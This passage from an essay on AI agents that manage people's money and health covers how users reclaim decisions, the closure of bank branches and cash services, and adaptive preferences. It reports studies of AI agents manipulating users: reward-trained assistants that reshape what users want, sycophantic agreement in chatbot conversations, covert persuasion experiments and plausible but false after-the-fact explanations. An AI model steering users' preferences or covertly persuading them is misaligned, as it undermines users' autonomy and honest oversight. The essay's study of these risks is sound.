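Companies have good reason to make changing agents easier. Google gains a customer if Ruth can bring her ChatGPT history to Gemini, but hardly any company gains if she starts doing her own tax return. This may be why the big assistants have import buttons and none of these guides explains how to carry on without an assistant. Even the import buttons may not last. The Data Transfer Initiative worries in *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) that companies will go back to trapping users with their own data once there is enough money in it.

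### Resuming after five years

Suppose Ruth's agent has chosen her doctors, insurance and investments for five years, and she now wants to choose them herself.

Most of the facts the agent has about her are also recorded elsewhere. Her doctor has a list of her medicines, and her bank can show her what she owns. She could collect all this in an afternoon, as long as both still deal with her directly.

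The agent's reasons are harder to find. She sees $12,000 in cash that earns almost nothing. The agent kept it in cash because she once mentioned that the roof would need replacing, but she has forgotten saying so. If nobody recorded the reason, she may think the cash is an oversight and invest it, then have to sell at a bad time to pay the roofer.

Medical decisions are better documented, because doctors usually write down why they changed a treatment. But they can only write down what they were told. If Ruth complained to her agent that a drug made her dizzy, and the agent found her a new doctor without telling either doctor about the dizziness, she might later agree to take the same drug again.

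A person who leaves an agent needs to understand only the decisions that still affect her. Suppose the agent made 400 decisions about her health and money, and 24 still matter. If she has a record of the reasons, she can review each decision in 15 minutes and finish in 6 hours. If she has to work out each decision again, at two hours each, she needs 48 hours. The record would therefore save her 42 hours, far more than the 2 hours and 20 minutes she would spend answering a new agent's extra questions.

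This cost probably stops growing after a while. Insurance policies expire and old investments get sold, so about as many of the agent's past decisions may still matter after ten years as after five. Some decisions also recur. When her insurance is due for renewal, Ruth can compare policies without knowing why the agent picked the present one. Her lost skill at comparing them is a further cost, which better records would not remove.

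### Krakauer's argument that control cannot return

Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, considers a person who is unsure what outcome to aim for and has a tool that can work this out better than she can. If the tool is also at least as good as she is at remembering and carrying out the steps, the task takes the least time when the tool sets the goal. In his model, control then passes to the tool and "cannot be taken back", because the person would have to rebuild the tool's way of choosing in her own head.

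How much she can rebuild depends on the size of what she has to learn, *m*, compared with how much she is able to learn, *B*. Her competence can't exceed

*τ* / (1 + *m*/*B*)

where *τ* measures how far the tool's workings are open to inspection. Krakauer sets *τ* at 0.9 for language models and *B* at 1,000. For someone who reconstructs and checks a model's answers, he sets *m* at 200, which gives a limit of 0.75. For someone who simply accepts the answers, *m* is 500 million and the limit is practically zero.

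Krakauer chose these numbers for illustration. He lists studies relevant to most parts of his model, such as the decline of unused skills, but none on whether people can recover control. He also softens the claim shortly afterward, writing that the change becomes "difficult to reverse".

The weakest step in Krakauer's argument is the assumption that Ruth must rebuild the agent's model. To take her savings back, she has to know enough to choose, but she doesn't have to choose the way the agent did. She could put half her money in a share fund and half in a bond fund, and even them up once a year. Her returns might be lower, and in a model where control goes to whoever reaches the goal fastest, the agent would stay in charge. But she may accept lower returns because she wants to decide. The argument is stronger if the agent has also been deciding what the money is for, and Ruth no longer has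 a view of her own.

His formula also allows for a handover, since an explanation can be far smaller than the model that produced it. A good agent could list the 24 decisions that still matter, with the reason for each, what would change it and the next deadline. Ruth could then spend a few months making each choice before hearing the agent's opinion. The Turkish students whose tutor had safeguards for learning suffered much less harm than those with the plain chatbot, so how an agent helps could matter a lot here too.

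Researchers could test this with people who had used an agent for several months. They could give some of them the kind of memory summary that assistants now export, give others a handover written for a human reader, and then have everyone make the decisions themselves. If the people with the handover decided better and were less likely to go back to the agent, poor records would be part of what makes leaving hard.

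A handover could also mislead Ruth. An agent asked to explain a five-year-old decision may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the choice, and she would have no way to tell. It is safer for the agent to record its reason when it decides. A note such as "Keep $12,000 in cash for the roof" takes a few seconds to write and would have kept her from investing the money.

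## The disappearance of services that people can use without an agent

Ruth could collect most of the facts about her savings in an afternoon, but only if her bank still had a human-facing channel. This is a way for a person to deal with an organisation without an agent, such as a counter, a telephone line or a readable website. If the bank closes all of these, she can't take her banking back, even if she has kept her skills and her agent has kept perfect records.

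### How a branch closes

Suppose a bank branch costs $100,000 a year to run, however busy it is, and earns $50 a year from each customer who uses it. It needs 2,000 customers to break even, and it has 3,000. Then 1,100 of them let agents do their banking instead. The remaining 1,900 bring in only $95,000 a year, so the bank closes the branch, and the customers who still used it can no longer do so.

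Suppose each person who left saved $20 worth of trouble a year, and each person who stayed would have paid $30 a year to keep the branch. The leavers gain $22,000 a year in total, and those who stayed lose $57,000. That loss comes to about $52 for each leaver, more than twice what she gained. No leaver had a reason to consider it, because the branch would have closed even if she had stayed. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision.

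Closing a branch isn't always a mistake. An extra $2.63 a year from each of the 1,900 would have covered the shortfall. If the branch was worth $30 a year to each of them, they would have done better to pay, but if it was worth only $2, it wasn't worth its cost.

The $50 should include only what the bank would lose by closing the branch, so it also depends on what other banks do. If every other branch in town has already shut, most customers have nowhere else to go and will stay with the bank anyway. If the bank would then lose only $20 per customer by closing, the branch needs 5,000 customers to be worth keeping.

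Reopening a branch is harder than keeping one open. If a new branch costs $200,000 to fit out and the bank wants that back over ten years, the branch needs 2,400 customers. Suppose 300 of the customers who left change their minds, so that 2,200 people now want a branch. That would have been enough to keep the old one open, but it is too few to open a new one. This is hysteresis even though nobody has lost a skill. The Access to Cash Review's *Final Report* (2019), from an independent British inquiry, describes a real case. Swedish central bankers and consumer groups told the inquiry to plan early, because the infrastructure for cash was nearly impossible to put back once it had gone.

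As with Kahn's railway, one person's handover alone hardly makes it harder to go back, but the handovers across a town together remove the services that people can use without an agent. People who never wanted an agent may then have to get one.

### Bank branches

British banks and building societies have closed 6,872 branches since January 2015, or 69 per cent of the network, according to Wilson's *Bank branch closures* (Which?, August 2026). City AM's *UK banks carry out sweeping branch closures as customers go digital* reports that Dutch banks closed 48 per cent of their branches in five years and Spanish banks closed 37 per cent. In 2025, 79.6 per cent of British people still lived within three miles of a larger bank's branch, down from 87 per cent in 2022, according to HM Treasury's *Government commits to safeguard face-to-face banking* (2026).

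Banks say they closed branches because customers had already moved online. But some of those customers probably moved online because their branch had closed, so the fall in branch use overstates how many people left by choice.

The British government commissioned an independent review of who had suffered from cutbacks to in-person banking. Its report, *Access to Banking Services*, published in November 2026, presents evidence that more than three million adults regularly rely on banking in person. It cites estimates suggesting that about 40 per cent of consumers had been unable to use a local in-person service after cutbacks, and that nearly one in five of those couldn't do the banking they needed. That would be almost 8 per cent of all consumers, though unmet need is hard to measure, according to the report. Older people, disabled people and those on low incomes had the most trouble.

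The effect of losing these services is hard to measure, partly because friends and relatives step in. A man who can't use the app may let his daughter do his banking after his branch closes. He has to delegate because the branch closed, unlike Ruth, who delegated first and might lose her branch later.

People may also need a branch badly but rarely. Wilson cites research by the charity Age UK in which managing the formalities after a death was among the services older people most often wanted in person, at 29 per cent. A widow who has to take over the household's finances may not have visited the branch for ten years, so she will have given the bank almost no reason to keep it open.

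### Cash and official letters

People in Sweden paid cash for 40 per cent of their most recent shop purchases fifteen years ago and 5 per cent in 2025, according to *Payments Report 2026* (2026), a survey-based report from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. Shops had refused cash from about one in three people who had wanted to pay with it. Almost half of those surveyed disliked the decline in cash use, although seven in ten households said they could manage without cash.

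The Riksbank counts only 32 places in Sweden where people can pay a bill over the counter without being a customer of that particular bank, 95 per cent fewer than in 2017. The fee can reach 200 kronor per bill. This is a serious problem for asylum seekers and others who haven't been able to open an account.

Fixed costs explain part of the decline of cash. The Access to Cash Review estimated that Britain's cash system cost about £5 billion a year, much of it fixed, or 38 pence for each of the 13 billion cash payments made in 2017. If payments halved and the total cost stayed the same, each payment would cost 77 pence. But Swedish businesses that had stopped taking cash mainly blamed security risks, according to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2025*. Some might have stopped even if their customers had kept paying in cash.

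The people who still depend on cash are mostly poor. In the British inquiry, over 15 per cent of people with incomes below £10,000 relied completely on cash, compared with under 2.5 per cent in every higher income group, and poverty predicted this reliance better than age did. *The Hidden Cost of Going Cashless* (Uss, 2026) quotes Pew Research Center figures for the United States, where 26 per cent of adults in households earning under $30,000 make all or almost all their purchases in cash, compared with 4 per cent in households earning $100,000 or more.

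Governments can withdraw a service while people still use it. Since 2014, Danish residents aged 15 and over have had to receive official letters electronically unless they are exempt. This helped reduce the volume of mail, and PostNord, the state-owned company that was the main letter carrier, stopped delivering letters in Denmark at the end of 2025. A private company still delivers them.

### Shops that sell to agents

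Businesses have started to build channels for agents. OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol are sets of technical rules that let an agent order and pay without using pages made for people. Visa has a protocol that lets an agent prove its identity to a shop. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), from Forter, which screens online orders for fraud, advises shops to publish prices and stock in a form that agents can read, and to stop blocking agents when they block other bots.

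Agents placed 197 times as many orders on Forter's network over the Thanksgiving shopping days of 2026 as in the 2025 peak season, but they started from almost nothing. More than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, yet agents placed only about one order in 6,150, according to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026). A bank branch with 3,000 customers that lost business at that rate would lose less than one customer's worth.

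Larger figures usually don't measure use by agents. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American retail sites rose 91 per cent in a year. Forter explains that this kind of traffic comes from people who click through from an assistant and still use the shop's ordinary pages.

Agents' share of orders could grow quickly. Another 197-fold rise would take it to about 3 per cent. In *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an executive at the consultancy Accenture put agents' share of American purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday at under 1 per cent and thought it could reach 10 per cent next year.

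Nobody has yet shown that any counter, telephone line or website closed because its customers had moved to agents. Bank branches and cash tills disappeared as people took up cards, websites and phones. Some companies have replaced telephone staff with chatbots, but they did so to save on wages, and customers without an agent find it just as hard to reach a person.

Agents may be helping to keep ordinary websites going. In the week of 23 November 2026, 80 per cent of the agent orders Forter recorded went through shops' own pages, up from 15 per cent in early September. Between those dates Meta launched Muse, which fills in the forms on a page much as a person would and now places over half of the agent orders on Forter's network. A shop that wants Muse's orders has to keep a working page, which people can use too. Google's Task mode phones businesses on the same lines that people use.

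This could change if shops come to prefer the protocols, which don't need a page. Even then, a website costs far less to run than a branch, so it could survive on far fewer users. It might get worse long before it closed, for example if a shop stopped paying for photographs because agents didn't need them.

### Laws that keep channels open

New York City has required shops to take cash since November 2020. By August 2022 it had received 600 complaints, carried out 219 inspections, issued 164 violations and fined businesses $161,095, according to Retail Brew's *Tender is the might* (2022). That is about $980 per violation, which a chain of shops can easily afford. ATM Marketplace's *Van Leeuwan backs off on cashless following NYC cash law* (2022) reports that the ice cream company Van Leeuwen paid thousands of dollars in fines and kept refusing cash until the city was about to take it to court.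 Inspectors now check for cash refusal on routine visits, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Enforcement of the cashless establishment ban* (2025). This evidence suggests that the law works better when officials enforce it hard, though it doesn't show what share of the city's shops comply.

*Guidance for Food Stores and Retail Establishments* (2026), from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that a café breaks the law if customers on the premises can pay only through an app. The department had sometimes read the law more leniently in the past. Orders that people pay for online while off the premises are still exempt, and that would cover most of what an agent buys.

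Since July 2026, Swedish law has required grocery shops and pharmacies with a staffed till to accept cash, but Dagens PS's *Trots ny lag* (2026) reports that the law carries no penalty and that nobody has proposed how to supervise it. Shops with only self-service scanning are exempt, so a shop could avoid the requirement by removing its last staffed till. Compliance may still be good, since Coop, which has about 800 Swedish shops, named only one that would keep refusing cash, after repeated robberies.

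Companies can also comply with a duty to provide access while the service gets worse. Swedish banks must ensure that 99.7 per cent of the population lives within 25 kilometres of somewhere to withdraw cash. In the summer of 2025, up to 30 per cent of the cash machines run by Bankomat, the main operator, were out of service at times, yet the banks still met the target. The Riksbank points out that they could count supermarkets where only customers of two banks can withdraw money. The duty does seem to have helped in the remote north, where the number of places to withdraw or deposit cash has fallen less than elsewhere.

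Britain has required large banks to fill gaps in access to cash since September 2024. The FCA, the country's financial regulator, told Parliament that there were 121 new banking hubs in the first year. These are shared branches where customers of any major bank can use the counter. Sharing lowers each bank's fixed costs, so four banks that split the $100,000 in the example would need only 500 customers each. But most hubs are closed at weekends, Wilson reports, and each bank usually sends its own staff only one day a week. The FCA also has no power to make shops accept the cash that people withdraw.

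In November 2026, the British government promised a law to protect banking in person. The law will probably work better if it also makes branches cheaper to run. The Access to Cash Review doubted that legislation could succeed against commercial incentives, and recommended lowering the cost of handling cash instead. In the example, the branch could stay open with its 1,900 customers if it cost $90,000 a year to run.

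A legal right to reach a human can be narrow. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for human review of certain decisions that a computer made alone and that seriously affect them, such as refusing a loan. A bank can comply without keeping a telephone line for anything else. None of the laws described here requires a shop that sells through agent protocols to keep a web page that people can read.

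### People whom agents could let back in

Agents could also make services usable for people who can't use them now. A woman who is losing her sight could have an agent read out a bank's form and type in her answers, and she would still make the decisions. Someone who gives a neighbour his card and PIN to do his shopping might be safer using an agent with a spending cap. The Independent Review expects better digital and telephone banking to reduce the number of people who need a branch, and agents might do the same.

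The number of people who would benefit is uncertain. The Access to Cash Review warned that vulnerable people are rarely early adopters and that companies tend to design technology for the mass market. People also need a device, a connection and usually a way to pay to use an agent, so an agent can do little for an asylum seeker without a bank account.

Someone who could never use the bank's website alone gives up nothing by relying on an agent, and she may make more of her own decisions than before. But the bank might take her success as a reason to close its counter. Her neighbour, who has always managed his own account at the counter, would then need an agent too.

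## When the principal no longer wants control

Even if her bank keeps its counter open, Ruth may leave her savings with the agent because she no longer wants to manage them. That could be sensible, as it probably is for most people who stay in a good pension fund. But if using the agent made her stop wanting control, the delegation is a ratchet, even though she could take the decisions back in an afternoon.

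### The fox and the grapes

In a fable by La Fontaine, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and says they are too green to eat. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fox to raise a problem for utilitarianism, which here means judging social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason for keeping them from him. Yet if we judge only by his wants, keeping them from him seems to do him no harm.

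Elster calls a preference adaptive if it has formed in response to what is available. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, he thinks people adjust unconsciously because it is painful to want something out of reach. He contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their wants to fit their situation. A keen sailor who moves inland, for example, might take up hiking and let his interest in boats fade. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, reports Elster's observation that planners usually learn to value what they can have, while people with sour grapes, the unconscious kind of adjustment, devalue what they can't have, often more than they need to.

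Unlike the fox in the fable, who could not reach the grapes, Ruth could usually take her decisions back with enough time and effort. If she tells herself that managing money is dull, she may be sparing herself the work of relearning how to do it.

### Three people who say the same thing

Suppose Joan, Peter and Ruth each tell a friend, "I'm happy to leave my savings to the agent."

Joan managed her own savings for two years. She did it reasonably well but disliked every evening she spent on it, so she handed the job to an AI agent, though she could take it back tomorrow.

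Peter used to enjoy managing his investments. After an AI agent had handled them for ten years, he tried to take them back. He couldn't follow the fee sheets and gave up, and within a month he was telling people that investing is tedious.

Ruth can still read a fee sheet and used to like comparing funds. But whenever she asked about a fund, her agent sent four pages of risks and offered to deal with it for her. After a year she stopped asking, and she believes she simply lost interest.

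*Preference Discovery*, an economics paper, discusses people who don't fully know their own tastes, such as someone who wrongly expects to dislike celeriac and could miss a lifetime of enjoying it. The paper suggests a reason to take Joan's word, which is based on experience, more seriously than that of a man who has had an agent since he was eighteen. He may be right that he would hate managing money, but he has never tried it.

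It's harder to tell whether Peter has sour grapes, because he would deny it. One clue is whether his attitudes fit together. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences and sour grapes does not. If Peter calls investing tedious but happily spends his Sundays investing his chess club's funds, he probably doesn't find it tedious. A more direct test would be to teach him to read fee sheets again and see whether his interest returns.

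We can't tell from Ruth's history alone whether her agent put her off choosing her own funds, since she might have got bored anyway. To find out how often this happens, researchers could randomly give some users an agent that answers such questions briefly and others one that answers at length. They could then compare how many in each group still want to choose their own funds a year later.

### Preference inversion

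Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, gave a name to something like Peter's condition in June 2026. They call it preference inversion, a state in which people experience their dependence on AI as a preference rather than a deficit. Three conditions must hold together:

- the person prefers to go on delegating;
- she can no longer do the task unaided to some required standard;
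- she discounts or denies the loss.

A person delegates rationally if she does so because the AI is better at the task, and she either could still do it herself or knows what she has given up.

The definition classifies Joan and Peter correctly. Joan can still manage her savings, so her preference isn't inverted, while Peter meets all three conditions. A more candid Peter, who said that he had lost the knack and missed it but didn't think it worth two years of study, wouldn't meet the definition. The definition covers people who have lost an ability without admitting it, but it misses people like Ruth, who still have the ability but whose agents have talked them out of using it.

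The third condition is also ambiguous, because "discounts" can mean two things. If it means thinking little of the loss, then someone who can no longer do long division and says it doesn't matter has an inverted preference, though she is probably right. If it means underestimating the loss, somebody has to decide how large the loss really is, which is what she and her critics disagree about. The required standard matters too, since hardly anyone could match a very good agent at choosing funds, but many people could avoid the worst ones.

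Margondai and colleagues offer a theory without data. They expect people to relearn lost skills faster than they first learned them, so they don't regard the condition as permanent. They worry that a population in this state wouldn't ask for its abilities back, which would make the problem political as well as technical. They recommend that individuals be sceptical of their own wish to delegate a task if they haven't recently tried it alone.

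### Why satisfaction is a risky target

If the company trained Ruth's agent to maximise her satisfaction, the agent could put her off managing her money without anyone having planned it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen. In one of its examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. During training, the assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat vegetables. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though this would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

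In their model, unlike the usual one, the way a person scores the system's actions can change, and the system can cause that change. Bob, for instance, doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He scores the first one the system shows him at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. The total is zero after two and positive from the third onwards, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead does best by converting him.

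An agent could gain from changing Ruth in the same way. Say she rates it 6 out of 10 each month because it makes choices she would like to make herself. If it spent three months steering her away from wanting to make them, she might rate it 4 in those months and 9 from then on. After five months, the ratings would total 30 whether or not it steered her. After a year, they would total 93 if it steered her and 72 if it left her alone. This can happen even if the agent has no wish to control her, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raised the ratings.

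Training the agent to consider only the next month would remove this gain, but some kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. A misleading headline gets a click today and reduces readers' trust in the site later, and only an agent that considers a longer period would take the lost trust into account. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of time span prevents every kind of unwanted influence.

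The deeper difficulty is deciding which judgement the agent should satisfy when Ruth, five years later, disagrees with what she thought at the start. The paper compares eight answers and finds a flaw in each.

| Preferences that count | What could go wrong for Ruth |
|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | The agent gains by making her easier to please |
| Hers at the end | Any influence is a success if she ends up approving of it |
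| Hers at the start | The agent holds her to wishes she has outgrown |
| Those she would have had without the agent | The agent can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her in ways she wouldn't want |
| Hers at each moment, provided the agent doesn't alter how they develop | Nearly anything useful might alter them, so the agent may do nothing |
| Hers about the next step only | The agent can't plan ahead, and influence that works at once still pays |
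| One set that somebody has judged to be correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| All those she could come to have | The agent may act only if no version of her would rather it did nothing, which can rule out almost everything |

Sticking to the principal's original wishes can leave her miserable, even though it may look safest. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. If an assistant pushes him into that life, he finds that he hates it, and an assistant that still followed his original ambition would keep him there.

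The last row does allow some help. Both the Ruth who wants control and the Ruth who doesn't would like lower fees for the same fund, so the agent may find her a cheaper version. They would disagree, though, about whether the agent should stop asking for her approval. Carroll and his colleagues doubt that any formula can settle such cases, but they point out that people manage without a theory when they help friends whose wishes change.

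### What happens in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of such influence in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 2025. They count a conversation as disempowering if it gives the user false beliefs, or leads her to make judgements that don't reflect her values or to act against them. Because transcripts rarely show what someone values, they mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm, which they had Claude rate from none to severe.

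Severe potential was rare. The most common kind was the potential to distort the user's beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Usually the chatbot agreed too eagerly with what the user already thought. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8 per cent for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent for health, and under 1 per cent for software.

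In the personal conversations, some people asked the chatbot what to say to a partner at every step and apparently sent its words unchanged. Some regretted it immediately and wrote things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs in only 0.018 per cent of conversations that people had acted against their values. This is probably an underestimate, since few people go back to a chatbot to say they regret taking its advice.

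In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got above-average approval. Approval was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, though this is partly true by definition, because regret was one of the signs. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. A company that relied on ratings would therefore learn about messages people regretted but miss false beliefs they were pleased with.

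These results are consistent with Carroll's worry but don't confirm it. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic uses to help train Claude by predicting which answers people will prefer. On 360 invented prompts, choosing the answers it scored highest had little effect on the rate of disempowering answers. So the training signal didn't push strongly towards such answers, but it didn't discourage them either. The test covered only single answers, whereas an agent might change Ruth's wishes over hundreds of them.

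The study also can't show whether anyone stopped wanting control, because it analysed each conversation separately. Under its definition, delegation isn't harmful in itself. Deferring to an AI, or losing a skill to it, counts as disempowerment only if the person's beliefs, judgements or actions suffer. By that standard, Peter may not be disempowered, as long as his agent picks funds he would approve of and he has an accurate idea of what it is doing.

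### Eight weeks of quiet argument

An experiment from November 2026 suggests that it is difficult to change people's minds without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 Americans four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

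The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was just detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open one.

This was partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. But among people who did hear the arguments, the estimated effect was still only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

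Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues think this would limit what a company could get away with. The limit would be weaker if leaving meant giving up the knowledge an agent had built up over five years.

So if Ruth's agent occasionally slipped into its messages a remark about how tedious investing is, she probably wouldn't change her mind much within two months. The effect might build up over years. If it grew by the same amount every eight weeks, it would match the effect of the open conversation after about 85 weeks. But weekly surveys during the experiment showed no clear sign of growth, so that estimate may be too pessimistic.

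The experiment provides less evidence about influence that doesn't depend on argument. The chatbot could only talk about basic income, and it couldn't make a basic income more or less pleasant to live on. An agent that runs Ruth's savings can make choosing a fund easy or exhausting every time she tries. Each task it does for her is also a chance to offer to do the next one. The researchers acknowledge that they gave their chatbot deliberately restrained instructions and didn't train it to persuade, though they also chose a subject on which opinions should be easy to shift.

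An agent can also persuade people openly. If Ruth asks whether she should hand over her pension, she starts the persuasive conversation herself. The 21-point effect was measured straight after the conversation and could fade. In an earlier part of the study, participants discussed social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably, and about 60 per cent of the change in their views remained three weeks later.

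### Has a contented principal lost anything?

The answer depends partly on what makes a life go well. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes theories on which people are well off if they are in certain mental states, such as happiness, from theories on which they are well off if they get what they prefer. Peter does well on both, because he is cheerful and his savings are where he wants them. He may do less well on the kind of preference theory the paper defends, which is based on informed preferences. If he would want his savings back if he learned that a month's study would be enough, his contentment now doesn't settle whether he is well off.

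Defenders of a principal who no longer wants control can reply that circumstances shape every preference, and that the critics' own preference for control may have adapted to theirs. Before there were agents, most people had to manage their own money, and some may have come to value doing it because they had no choice. It is also paternalistic to tell a contented adult that he doesn't really want what he says he wants, especially if the next step is to restrict his agent for his own good.

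The case against this relies on autonomy, meaning roughly that people decide for themselves what matters to them. On a well-known view from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, autonomy depends on whether a person can reflect on her wants and accept or change them in light of her deeper preferences. Colburn discusses an objection by Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and wishes she had no such disobedient wants. If her deeper preference has authority, she becomes more autonomous by learning to want to wash them. That seems backwards, because the deeper preference itself came from her upbringing. Peter might likewise approve, on reflection, of his wish to delegate because ten years with an agent have shaped what he approves of.

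Colburn's own test is whether the explanation for a preference has to stay hidden from the person who has it. He borrows the example of a cinema that flashes adverts for ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice. People come out wanting ice cream and think they want it for its taste. Once they know about the adverts, they must either find another reason to want it or regard the desire as an intrusion.

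Joan passes this test because she knows why she gave up control of her savings and the reason still convinces her. Peter fails if he calls investing tedious only because he can't do it, since he couldn't recognize that reason and still sincerely believe investing is tedious. Ruth also fails if she lost interest only because her agent made choosing a fund exhausting. If the agent had openly argued that she should delegate and she had agreed, her preference would pass, although Colburn doesn't claim that passing is enough to make a preference autonomous. On this view, the quiet remarks about basic income threatened autonomy more than the open conversation did, even though the conversation changed far more minds.

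We usually hold people responsible for their preferences if they shaped their own characters, but not if others planted those preferences in them without consent. In *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building*, Zimmerman (2003) argues that people can also compromise their own freedom, through the process that gives them sour grapes. On his view, Peter doesn't necessarily have less to complain of than Ruth just because nobody put him off investing.

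Ruth could also ask for the influence. Suppose she worries about money every night, has failed to stop, and tells her agent to make her stop caring by whatever subtle means will work. Colburn considers a similar case in a footnote and counts it as character planning, because the decision was open even if the methods weren't. A year later she would be as indifferent to her savings as if the agent had acted without asking, and the two cases would differ only in their history.

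Views of this kind give a reason to doubt Peter's preference, but they don't show that he would be happier in charge of his savings, because an adaptive preference can still suit the person who has it. They also don't justify taking his agent away. Offering him help, such as a free lesson in reading fee sheets or the periodic check-ins that Sharma and colleagues suggest for AI assistants, is much less open to the charge of paternalism.

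A firmer approach would be for the agent to withhold its choice of fund until the user had made her own. This would work better but annoy more people. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment in which prompts to think first made people less likely to accept an AI's wrong suggestions, but took more effort and were less popular. Making this approach the default would protect Peter, but it would give Joan more of the evenings she disliked. An optional lesson would hardly burden Joan, but Peter would probably decline it too, since he finds investing tedious.

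## How often people do take decisions back

Peter tried to take back his investment decisions and gave up. It would be useful to know how many people give up as he did, how many succeed and how many never try. The best measure would be the share of delegated decisions that people later take back, counting only people who are free to do so. Nobody seems to have published this figure for AI agents, so the evidence comes from programmers, investors and students in experiments.

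Most of the available figures measure how many people quit an agent, which is slightly different from how many take the decision back. Suppose 1,000 people let agents manage their savings, and 200 of them (20 per cent) quit within three years. If 120 of those moved to another company's agent and 50 left their money where it was, only 30 (3 per cent of the original 1,000) went back to managing their savings themselves.

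A low rate of taking decisions back could mean that people are stuck or that they are content, as most investors in target-date funds seem to be. A low annual rate can also add up over time. If 4 per cent of the users who still delegate a decision take it back each year, about a third of the original users will have done so after ten years.

### Programmers who stop approving

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) comes closest to measuring how often people take decisions back from an AI agent. It covers Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

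The default was to approve everything by hand, so inertia can't explain why people moved toward auto-approval, though it may explain why they took so long. A programmer who wanted full auto-approval on her first day might not get round to changing the setting for 100 sessions, and her delay would look like slowly growing trust.

Some of the rise could also have occurred because people who check each action were more likely to stop using the product. For example, a product might start with 100 users, of whom 20 auto-approve everything and 80 check each action. If checking is tiresome, perhaps 12 of the 20 and only 18 of the 80 remain after 750 sessions. The share who auto-approve would then have risen from 20 to 40 per cent (12 of 30), although nobody changed their habits.

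The figures would also be consistent with many people going back to checking. If all 100 people stayed, 30 checkers stopped checking, and 10 people went back to it, the share who auto-approve would again rise from 20 to 40 per cent. Of the 50 people who had ever auto-approved, 10 would then have taken approval back. Anthropic reports only the net change, so we can't tell from its study how often this happened.

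Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that the experienced users had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. They may also have been giving Claude harder tasks, which need more correction.

When users interrupt Claude, they usually aren't taking a decision back. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7 per cent, the user had received enough help to go on alone, and in another 7 per cent, the user wanted to take the next step themselves. If these shares also hold for experienced users, who interrupted 9 per cent of turns, they took over the work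 in about one turn in 80, and they may have handed the next task straight back to Claude.

Claude also returned some decisions unprompted, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35 per cent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. People can therefore keep making some decisions without having to take them back, as long as developers build agents that ask.

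It's unclear how much control people give up when they stop approving actions. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article, puts the approval rate for permission requests at 93 per cent. People who approve by reflex lose little by turning the requests off, while those who carefully refuse one in 14 give up some real control. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a middle option that users can now choose, in which another AI system checks each action for signs that it could be destructive, such as deleting many files. A programmer who becomes nervous about full auto-approval can therefore have software check the actions instead of going back to checking them herself.

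Programming may be a poor guide to the rest of Ruth's life. Programmers can safely let an agent do more and step in later because they can run the code to see whether it works, but Ruth can't test a doctor that way. Anthropic expects the shift away from approving each action to be slower or different in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

### Investors who leave a robo-adviser

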